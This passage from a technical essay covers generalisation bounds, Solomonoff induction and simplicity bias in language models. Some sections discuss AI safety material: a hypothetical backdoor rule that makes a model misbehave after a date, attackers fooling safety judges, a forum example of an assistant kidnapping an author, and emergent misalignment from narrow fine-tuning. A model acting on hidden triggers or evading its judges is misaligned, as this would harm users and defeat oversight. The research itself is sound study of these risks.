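Taking logarithms gives 2nt² = L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ), and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The bound holds for every model simultaneously, including whichever one training finds. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives this proof with any prior P(h) in place of 2^(−L(h)).

If L = 1,000,000 bits (125 kilobytes) and δ = 0.05, then L ln 2 is about 693,000 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so requiring 95% confidence barely increases the bound. With n = 50 million examples, the square root is about 0.083, and a model with a training error of 2% has an error of at most 10.3% on new data. With n = 50,000, the square root is about 2.6. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless, which researchers call vacuous. For a description of this length, the bound remains vacuous until n reaches about 350,000.

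Networks can memorise random labels, and the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee when they do. Random yes-or-no labels for n examples contain n bits of information, so a model that reproduces them all needs a description of about n bits. The square root is then √((ln 2)/2), or about 0.59, for any large n. Since the training error is zero, the bound on the error for new data is also about 0.59, which is no better than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Older measures such as the VC dimension depend on everything a network could represent, so they are the same whether the network was trained on real or random labels.

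### Why any code will do

The proof requires only that the code used to measure L satisfies Kraft's inequality and was fixed before anyone saw the data, so the bound holds even though K cannot be computed. A poor code makes L larger than necessary, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

Wilson's method is to train a model with any optimiser, measure its training error, and use the size of the stored file as the description length. The architecture and the script that loads the file don't depend on the training data, so they count as part of the decoder and add nothing to the description length. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional complexity K(h|A), where A is the architecture. Marking where the file ends adds only about 40 bits for a file of a million bits.

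The code must be fixed in advance, which also limits how much anyone can exploit the choice of reference machine. If we could choose the machine after training, we could always pick one that gives the trained model a one-bit description, and every bound would look excellent.

### From one model to a spread of models

PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this result from a single model to a probability distribution Q over models. They compare Q with a prior P, again fixed before the data, by means of the KL divergence, KL(Q‖P). This is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when we draw h from Q, and it measures how far Q departs from P. A standard version, which Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, attribute to McAllester and Maurer, is

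average error on new data ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

If P is the universal prior, with P(h) proportional to 2^(−K(h)), and Q puts all its weight on one model h, then the divergence is at most K(h) ln 2. The result is the description-length bound again, apart from a small logarithmic term.

Spreading Q over many models can reduce the divergence. If 1,024 models have the same prior probability and perform equally well, making Q uniform over them instead of picking one lowers the divergence by ln 1,024 nats, or ten bits, because we no longer need to specify a single model. Trained networks often tolerate small changes to their parameters, so the reduction can be large.

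For years, bounds of this kind were vacuous for networks of practical size. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues proved that, with at least 95% confidence, a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error rate of 90%.

### Bounds for language models

The proof assumes independent examples and a bounded loss. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Consecutive tokens are not independent, and the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, has no upper limit. Treating whole documents as the independent examples solves the first problem, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a useful bound would require compressing the model so severely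 that it no longer predicts well.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, worked with individual tokens instead. They used an inequality for dependent sequences, and they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, which caps the loss. They studied compute-optimal models, which get the best results from a fixed amount of computing and have about 20 training tokens per parameter. Let C be the description length per training token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and V the number of possible tokens. Their bound has the form

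loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and √(2C) accounts for the loss added by the mixing. The quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding each parameter to a few bits to shorten the description.

In their illustration, V is 50,000 and each parameter takes 3 bits, which makes C about 1/9. The added terms then total about 1.8 nats per token, of which C ln V contributes 1.2. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, which is loose but far from vacuous, since random guessing would give about 11. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to about 45.

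They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. The bound improved as the models grew. The largest term, C ln V, stayed constant because the bits per parameter and tokens per parameter were fixed, so the improvement came from the training loss and the smaller terms.

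Finzi and colleagues argued that C itself should fall with scale, based on an estimate of how much information each model had absorbed. They made the estimate by comparing the model's losses during training with its final loss, and found that it grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. But the estimate is not a rigorous upper bound, and for models of Pythia's size it was larger than the quantised file.

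The guarantee also covers only how well the model would predict if the source supplied a fresh next token for each context in the training text. Finzi and colleagues say that the step from this to predicting whole new texts still needs to be understood.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much shorter code for language models. The length of a quantised file grows with the number of parameters, however little they have learned. At 4 bits each, a billion parameters take 4 billion bits even before training, when a short program and a random seed would reproduce them exactly. A description of how training produced the parameters can therefore be shorter than a description of the parameters themselves.

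An older method, prequential coding, does this by transmitting the training data, compressed with the help of the model as it learns. The receiver decodes the data and repeats the training. The weakness is that the code must reproduce every unpredictable detail of the text, including those that leave no useful trace in the model. For the models that Qiu and colleagues tested, the code took more bits than storing each parameter at full 32-bit precision.

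Requential coding replaces the real data with data that the model generates itself. It uses a student, which is the model the code describes, and a teacher, which usually trains on real data. Each training step works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver hold identical copies of the student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate training batches.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the result a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
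3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on that batch.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If Q_t and P_t are the distributions of the teacher and the student at step t, the number takes about KL(Q_t‖P_t) bits on average, plus a small overhead. When teacher and student agree, almost any candidate is acceptable and the message is very short. If the teacher produces only batches of a kind that the student generates once in 1,000 tries, the number will typically be around 1,000, which takes about ten bits to write. The whole description consists of these messages, so its length depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, and not directly on the number of parameters or the unpredictability of the text.

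Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on two collections of text and one of images. Requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. For compute-optimal language models, the total code length was close to one bit per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, reducing the code length from 4 bits to 1 bit per parameter lowers the term C ln V from about 1.5 nats to about 0.4.

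The resulting bounds were better than those from 4-bit quantisation, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding the weights did not harm performance. The bounds also tightened as models grew, because larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. At the same loss, larger models even had shorter total descriptions than smaller ones. This is partly because decoding a larger model takes more computation, which description length does not count. If the trend continued indefinitely, the bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new tokens would shrink to zero, but this extrapolates from the models measured.

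The code also registers memorisation. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew fast enough to outweigh the gain. The bound was at its best after about one pass through the data. (Qiu and colleagues also use the code to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure that a model can learn from a dataset.)

Encoding a large model this way would be impractically slow, because each additional bit of the message roughly doubles the number of candidates to generate. Qiu and colleagues instead drew batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. This is enough for a bound, because the proof requires only that a short code exists.

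### Paying only for the change

Developers often take a finished base model and train it further for a particular task. If the base model is fixed before the new training data are drawn, it can be part of the decoder, and L then covers only the change. If L had to cover the whole model, a model of 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each would need a description of 16 billion bits. With 456,000 training examples, the square root in the bound would be about 110, and anything above 1 is useless.

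Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to a common way of improving a model's reasoning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts. They first trained a teacher from the base model Qwen3.5-4B without regard to description length. They then trained a student to imitate it using TinyLoRA, which represents the change to the base model with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The bound doesn't depend on how the student was found, so the teacher's complexity doesn't loosen it.

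The datasets contained about 456,000 mathematics problems, 505,000 programming tasks, 439,000 general-knowledge questions and 2.5 million database queries. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's. For the three smaller datasets, the penalty for description length was 7–8%, which implies a change of only about a kilobyte under the formula. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

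*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses a still shorter description. Its judges are language models that decide whether another model's response is safe. In the most extreme case, Lamb and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge with one adjustable number in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. The usual format also stores a 16-bit scale factor for every layer, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale factor across all layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labelled examples, the simple formula at the start of this section would give a gap of 0.14 for 576 bits and 0.05 for 80, though their own bound is tighter. Across five judges, four benchmarks and two measures of error, the shared scale factor gave the best guarantee in all 40 cases.

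Developers could get a guarantee more simply by testing the finished model on examples kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, with no term for description length, and 1,000 such examples give a gap of 0.039, smaller than the gap that 10,000 training examples give for the 80-bit change. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are often too scarce to set aside, and that a test score gives little insight into which properties of a model make it generalise. The second reply is more convincing. As certificates, these bounds mostly serve the same purpose as an ordinary test, but a test can't connect performance with simplicity.

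The base model must also be independent of the new training data, which is hard to verify. Zhu and colleagues used mathematics problems from a public collection dated 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so its developers could have trained it on some of those problems. If they did, the proof does not strictly apply.

### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson argues that these bounds remove much of the mystery, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He rejects the common view that theory can't account for models that have more parameters than examples, or that can fit pure noise and still do well on real data. He shows the same behaviour in a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial can pass through random points exactly, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve.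 On his account, a model can safely be very flexible if it is also biased towards simple solutions, and the bounds express this mathematically.

This explains how such models can generalise at all. But a bound takes the trained model's short description as given, and would still hold if training almost never found such models. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson also calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. The prior over functions, P(f), could explain part of this, because a function that takes up a large share of parameter space has a short code. However, the direct evidence for such large shares comes mainly from small networks.

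Another limitation, which Bazinet and colleagues point out, is that many bounds apply only to a modified version of the network people use. Finzi and colleagues' guarantee is for a rounded and smoothed model, and the requential code describes the student. To extend a guarantee to the original network, Bazinet and colleagues measure how often it disagrees with the modified one on fresh, unlabelled data. If the modified network has an error of at most 10% and the two disagree on at most 3% of inputs, the original has an error of at most 13%. After adding a margin for sampling error, they obtained useful guarantees for unmodified networks, including GPT-2 on product reviews.

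### New data must come from the same source

For safety, the most important condition is that the new data come from the same source as the training data. The first step of the proof relies on this, because Hoeffding's inequality compares the average of a sample with the average of the distribution that produced it. The formula does not measure how far later inputs differ from the training data.

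Suppose two models behave identically throughout training, but one contains an extra rule that makes it misbehave after a certain date. If the rule takes 100 bits, it lengthens a million-bit description by 0.01%. In the example with 50 million training examples, this raises the bound by about four millionths, so the guarantee is practically the same for both models. It holds as long as new inputs resemble the old ones, and it stops applying to both models once the date passes.

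Even when new data come from the same source as the training data, the guarantee covers only the average error. A judge with a certified error of 5% could misclassify every instance of a particular attack if that attack makes up no more than 5% of the data.

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the inputs in use differ from those in training, unless someone collects labelled examples from the new source. For that case they prove another bound, which does not depend on description length. It amounts to an ordinary test on the new data, so a simple model gets no better guarantee than a complex one with the same score.

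Lamb and colleagues' guarantee for the judges holds only if the supervised model, its settings, its standing instructions and the mix of user requests stay the same as when the bound was computed. The mix may include hostile requests, as long as they keep arriving in the same proportions. But an attacker who searches for responses that the judge wrongly passes as safe changes the mix, so the guarantee no longer holds.

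## Do large language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Many theorems about learning concern an ideal reasoner that starts from the universal prior. They include Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors and results about ideal agents and systems that imitate people. These theorems apply to a language model only to the extent that it resembles the ideal reasoner, whereas the description-length bounds hold for any model with a short description.

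Claims that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction are usually about how a trained model uses its context, the text before the next token. Solomonoff induction would weigh every program that could have produced that text. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it processes the context, so any such weighing has to happen in its internal computation.

### Prediction as compression

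A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress text. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. She keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides it in the same way among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. She then sends a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the tokens.

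Each token multiplies the width of the interval by p, and identifying an interval of width w takes log₂(1/w) bits, plus at most two. The code length is therefore

−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p_t,

plus at most two bits for the whole text. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten.

Apart from the unit, this sum is the loss that training minimises. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token compresses text to about 2.9 bits per token, whereas treating 50,000 possible tokens as equally likely takes about 15.6 bits per token. Conversely, a code that takes L(x) bits for x defines a probability of 2^(−L(x)).

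Solomonoff induction is the extreme case of a good compressor. Its prior M includes every computable predictor P with a weight of about 2^(−K(P)), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(P)) · P(x). Its code for x is therefore at most about K(P) bits longer than P's, a property called dominance. If a language model has 16 billion bits of parameters, Solomonoff induction's code for a text is at most about 16 billion bits longer than the model's, however long the text. The language model has no such guarantee against other predictors.

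### A lower bound on the universal prior

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, use arithmetic coding to connect training with the universal prior. For any text x, they build a program from the trained model, the compressed code for x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed that the model uses to continue the text. They then include the model in the reference machine, so each program needs only the other three parts. M̄(x) denotes the sum of 2^(−length) over these programs, one for each seed.

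All these programs produce texts that begin with x, so M(x) already includes them, and M̄(x) ≤ M(x). Lower loss means a shorter code for x and hence a larger M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates the universal prior. They also show that predictions from M̄ approximately match the model's next-token probabilities when the context is long.

The inequality is correct, but lower bounds on M are easy to get. The same construction, applied to a predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half, also yields an M̄ that lies below M. The predictions of this M̄ must again match those of the predictor used to build it, because the construction takes its code lengths from that predictor.

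Better training raises the lower bound but can leave it far below M. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a language model that has neither memorised them nor learned to calculate them needs about 3.3 million bits to encode the first million. M̄ is then too small by a factor of roughly 2^(3,300,000). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that Wan and Mei explicitly assume, in a later version of their work, that M̄ is close to M.

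Building the trained model into the reference machine also makes the programs look short, because on an ordinary machine each would have to include billions of bits of parameters. The description-length bounds do not allow the model to be built into the machine in this way.

Wan and Mei also tested a practical recommendation to fill a prompt with examples on which the model has little confidence in the right answer. This gave higher accuracy than high-confidence examples in all 12 combinations of four models and three classification tasks, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the theory, because anyone who thinks people learn more from hard examples would have made the same recommendation.

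### Training on random programs

A network could come closer to Solomonoff induction if its training data came from random programs. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some collection, and let ξ be the resulting mixture of sources. The expected loss of a predictor ρ is then

H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖ρ),

where H(ξ) is the unpredictability of the data themselves, which no predictor can reduce. The loss is lowest when ρ equals ξ. The best predictor therefore acts as a Bayesian, working out from the context which sources are likely and averaging their predictions. If the sources are random programs, the best predictor is Solomonoff induction.

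In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) fed random bits to a universal machine, with limits on program length, running time and output length, and trained standard networks on the outputs. They proved that the ideal result of such training converges to Solomonoff induction as the limits and the amount of data grow. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

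Most random programs do little of interest. The team drew programs from a different distribution and got 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that this change preserves universality under mild conditions, because it is equivalent to switching to another reference machine.

Their clearest result comes from a simpler kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a variable number of the symbols just before it. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian optimum for such data. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) matched this optimum on sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks did better in every architecture they tried. Large transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also transferred what they had learned to other tasks.

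So networks can learn to make Bayesian predictions over a family of sources when the training data come from that family. But language models learn mostly from human writing, so by the same formula their ideal predictor is a mixture over the sources of that writing, weighted by how often each occurs. A pattern that people rarely write down gets little weight in this mixture, even if a short program can generate it.

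Whether a model trained on text can still do the other task is an empirical question. *LLM In Context Learning as Approximating Solomonoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GPT-2 models on 10,000 binary sequences from an approximation of the universal prior. The author set out to refute the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but the models did reasonably well. The author still considered it "unclear" whether they approximate it or do something else that happens to work.

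### What the training objective leaves open

Zenil and colleagues' main argument starts from the same formula for the loss. Given unlimited data, a flexible enough model that minimises the loss reproduces the distribution of its training data. The objective does not list programs or weight them by 2^(−|p|). More computing power brings the model closer to the same target distribution, and filtering or reweighting the data only changes that target. Any preference for short programs must therefore come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure.

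This refutes the claim that minimising the loss is enough to produce Solomonoff induction. It doesn't show that trained models lack a similar bias towards simplicity, and Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a bounded version of the procedure. With finite data, many predictors fit the training set and the objective doesn't distinguish between them, so a simplicity bias like that of random networks could still determine which one the model learns.

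They also argue that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff-like reasoning. In one experiment, predictors were given the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to generate the next 64. Context tree weighting had a lower loss on the next bit than a small transformer (0.81 against 6.89), but both got only 54% of the generated bits right, which is close to chance. A predictor that averaged over all compatible rules from a list of 11,250 got 75% right.

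That predictor had a large advantage, since the true rule was always on its list, while the transformer had only the 16 bits to train on. The experiment also gives little support to the universal prior, because the version that gave shorter rules more weight scored only 65%, below the version that weighted all rules equally.

### Tests on deployed models

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models, from five families and with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, they listed 177,591 simple rules for generating such sequences and weighted each by 2^(−length). The rule "output 1 for ever" is 3.58 bits long, "repeat 01" is 6.17, and a rule that computes each digit from the previous two is 20.43.

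The main test was for dominance. A mixture that gives a predictor weight w can fall at most log₂(1/w) bits behind that predictor. The researchers chose the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far, and gave it a weight of 0.10 in their reference mixture, so the mixture can trail it by at most 3.32 bits. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best language model trailed the KT code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

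However, the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight chosen for the KT code. Solomonoff induction would base this weight on the length of the code's program. If the program took 130 bits on the reference machine, Solomonoff induction could trail the KT code by up to 130 bits, and all 26 models would be within that limit. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy dominance with a larger constant.

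Longer sequences are more informative, because dominance requires the deficit to stop growing. Over 256 digits, the deficits of the three models nearest the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, while those of three others kept growing. This is evidence against dominance for the latter three, though 256 digits cannot establish what happens in longer sequences.

A second test checked whether any weighting of the listed rules could reproduce a model's predictions. In 80 of 91 cases none could, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. But a model fails this test if it gives any probability to continuations that none of the listed rules predict, so Solomonoff induction over all programs would fail it too.

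The researchers also measured how the models' losses depended on rule length, using a scale where 0 matches the reference mixture and 1 matches the KT code. In the Qwen3.5 family the value fell from 1.42 to 0.08 as the models grew, while in the gemma-4 family it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the Qwen trend. Further training of a 14-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or to reason barely changed its value, which stayed between 0.06 and 0.11. These results don't establish an effect of model size in either direction, and they show that such measurements depend strongly on input format.

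### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

No computable predictor, including a language model, can match Solomonoff induction on every sequence. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described how to construct a sequence that defeats any given computable predictor. At each step, the predictor estimates how likely the next bit is to be 1, and the sequence continues with whichever bit it rated less likely. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Solomonoff induction eventually learns the sequence, but if the predictor is a language model of 16 billion bits, the general limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes allows about 22 billion before it does.

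Putnam's argument also causes trouble for two common defences of Solomonoff induction. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary reference machine, and defenders reply that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation. Each reply is reasonable, but resorting to a computable approximation undermines the reply about convergence.

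The convergence proof requires that neither prior rule out anything to which the other gives positive probability. Universal priors satisfy this condition because each contains the other with some positive weight. Computable approximations may not, because each gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between approximations. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data. Allowing only approximations that rule out the same things would restore convergence, but they would then all exclude some computable patterns from the start.

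Appealing to Solomonoff induction does not show that a language model's architecture or training data is irrelevant. No general theorem guarantees that two different models' predictions will converge given enough of the same text. A useful claim that a model approximates Solomonoff induction has to specify a reference machine, a range of inputs and a measure of error.

### How much a small gap can cost

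Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied one such measure. They considered a predictor ρ whose total expected loss, over the whole sequence, is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture ξ. If we average over sources in proportion to their weights in ξ, the extra squared prediction error is at most of order η. For one particular source μ under the universal prior, the total error can be of order

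K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)),

and Li and Teng proved that this worst case occurs for infinitely many sources.

Suppose a source has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, and always begins with an opening of about the same probability. A predictor could match the ideal mixture everywhere else but guess blindly for a million steps after this opening. Each blind guess adds at most one bit to the loss, so the expected extra loss is about a million divided by a billion, or 0.001 bits. Developers would never notice this in the average loss, but on that source the predictor accumulates a squared error of half a million, while the ideal mixture's is at most about 21.

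Li and Teng also proved that if the mix of sources changes after training but no source becomes more than C times as common, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. Developers can therefore protect against failures in rare but important situations by making those situations more common in the training data.

Even the average guarantee is hard to obtain, because η is the excess loss summed over the whole context. A model whose loss exceeds the ideal by only 0.01 bits per token has an η of 1,000 bits over 100,000 tokens.

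### Which resemblances other arguments can use

The equivalence between loss and code length is exact, so it applies to any language model. It is also reasonable to treat a well-trained model as a rough Bayesian mixture over the sources of its training text, but only in arguments about average performance on similar text. The claim that the model gives most weight to the shortest program needs separate evidence.

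Language models don't inherit the guarantees that make Solomonoff induction universal. An argument may depend on the predictor giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, or on a limit to its total error for each possible source. Low average loss guarantees neither, and any computable predictor lacks both for some sequences. This matters most for safety arguments about rare situations. For instance, one theorem about keeping an agent close to an imitation of humans assumes the imitator is Bayesian. Applying it to a language model would require evidence about how that model behaves in the unusual contexts the proof relies on.

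## Can simplicity predict what a model does on inputs unlike its training data?

Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into two classes, and every training picture shows either a red circle (class 1) or a blue square (class 0). Four rules fit the training data perfectly: class 1 could mean red, round, both, or either. The rules disagree only about red squares and blue circles, which never appear in training, so the training score can't be used to tell which rule the network has learned. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests cannot establish that a widely used model is safe, because two models with the same score may compute their answers in different ways.

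Description-length bounds don't help here, because they assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. But if training reliably finds the simplest rule that fits, anyone who can identify that rule can forecast how the network will label a red square.

### The simplest rule depends on the encoding

We can describe each picture with a colour bit and a shape bit, or replace one of them with a mismatch bit, which is 1 when the colour and shape bits differ.

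| Picture | Colour bit | Shape bit | Mismatch bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (training) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of the three bits identify the picture. If the network receives the colour and shape bits, the two rules are equally simple, because each copies one bit. If it receives the shape and mismatch bits, the shape rule still copies one bit, but the colour rule is longer because it has to flip the shape bit whenever the mismatch bit is 1. If it receives the colour and mismatch bits, the shape rule is longer. The invariance theorem doesn't determine which rule is simpler, because translating between these encodings takes about as many bits as the difference in length between the rules.

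Real networks usually receive pixels, which make colour easier to learn than other properties such as shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured this on DSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes to which they added colours. For each of four properties, they looked for the smallest version of a standard image network that could learn to label images by that property with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, but even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. But a program drew these images from a list of settings, one for each property, so a network that received the list instead of the pixels could learn any of the four labelling rules by reading one entry.

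### Forecasting what an instructed system will do

In a forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, David Holmes proposed using simplicity bias to forecast how an AI system will carry out an instruction. In his example, a future version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, receives the request "tell me a story", which wasn't in its training set. Two settings of its parameters both give the right response to every request in the training set. With the first, Siri copies a story from the internet, and with the second, it kidnaps a great author and forces them to write one. Holmes predicted that training would strongly favour the first setting, because the instructions for copying a story are much shorter.

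He acknowledged that the claim tends to break down under close inspection. The request "tell me a story" has the same length whichever action follows, so the two options are equally simple if the reference machine is the language that Siri parses. He suggested measuring the length of the messages that Siri would have to send to its sub-agents, or to its kidnapping drones.

One reader objected that it can be simple to build a new agent to do a task even when it is complicated to explain what that agent would do. Holmes replied that a short description of such an agent is already a short program for the task. He is right, but this undermines his forecast, because the rule "take whatever action most reliably satisfies the request" is short and could produce a long kidnapping plan. Simplicity bias applies to the whole function from requests to actions, so comparing the lengths of two actions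 is weak evidence of which function training will find.

Another reader found the proved upper limit on a function's probability not very interesting, since its proof only describes a function through the map that produces it. Holmes agreed about the proof and said he was more interested in the examples where probabilities come close to the limit. But some functions have probabilities well below the limit, as the 1001 pattern showed, so the forecast could fail even if copying were the simpler function. The same reader doubted that the research would help alignment more than it helped developers build more capable systems. A third disagreed, arguing that alignment depends heavily on understanding what training favours.

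### Shortcuts

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can build datasets in which several features predict the label equally well. A shortcut is a feature that works in training but isn't the one the designers intended. Animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

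In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on datasets in which any one feature was enough for perfect accuracy. One dataset joined handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. In the synthetic datasets, a single threshold could separate the classes along one coordinate, while the classes alternated in five bands along others. When the team scrambled all the complex features after training, the networks' outputs stayed the same. The networks had relied only on the simplest feature, although they were able to learn the complex ones. Increasing the number of complex features made no difference.

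Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these datasets were artificial because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined the term rigorously and established simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on DSprites images in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted one of three labels, then tested them on images where these cues conflicted. All three relied mainly on colour, and two scored at chance on the other cues. The third, a convolutional network, also picked up the other cues, in the order scale, shape, orientation, which is also the order of the parameter counts.

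The team attributed the preference to the parameter-function map, arguing that simple solutions take up more of parameter space. To test this, they moved a trained network's parameters away from a solution based on one cue, retrained it, and measured how large the move could be before the network switched to a different cue. The distance was largest for colour, followed by shape, scale and orientation. This matches the order predicted by complexity, except that shape and scale are swapped.

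On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. No combination of these cues seemed to explain their near-perfect scores on ordinary test images, so the team suspected that the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because we can only compare the complexity of rules we have thought of, and the simplest rule may not be among them.

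The ranking of cues can also depend on the network's architecture. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that ordinary ReLU networks relied mostly on the digit in collages of digits and photographs. Replacing the ReLUs with specially learned activation functions could shift the preference towards either the digit or the photograph. A forecast of a model's behaviour therefore has to use a measure of complexity that fits its architecture.

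### When narrow training has broad effects

A similar ambiguity arises on a larger scale in language models. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect. Such advice fits both the rule "give bad advice about medicine" and the rule "give bad advice about everything", and models often learn the second.

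Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to find out why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They wanted to compare this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine, but the narrow one was difficult to produce. Mixing in good advice on other subjects failed. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when they added enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

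They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on non-medical questions, measured as the KL divergence from the original model. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The team trained narrow and general versions of three kinds of modification: a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which are small sets of extra weights. A higher rank allows a more complicated change.

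They then compared the solutions in three ways:

- For efficiency, they rescaled each modification to various sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller modification.
- For stability, they added random noise to the modification. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every noise level.
- They removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training. The models became generally misaligned.

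Neither efficiency nor stability is a count of bits, but both have a connection with description length. Take the PAC-Bayes bound, and let the prior P be a Gaussian of width s centred on the unmodified model. Let Q be a Gaussian of the same width centred on the modification w. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖² / 2s²,

where ‖w‖ is the size of the modification. A small modification therefore has a short description for someone who already has the original model. If the modification also tolerates noise, s can be larger, and the description becomes shorter still.

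The general solution is a small change to the parameters but has a large effect on behaviour. Its answers diverged from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, even on medical questions. The team suggested that pretraining had already given the model an efficient internal representation of misalignment. If so, "be harmful" would take only a short instruction to specify to someone who already had the model, much as a program can be short when it calls a library function.

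### Simpler, or a better fit?

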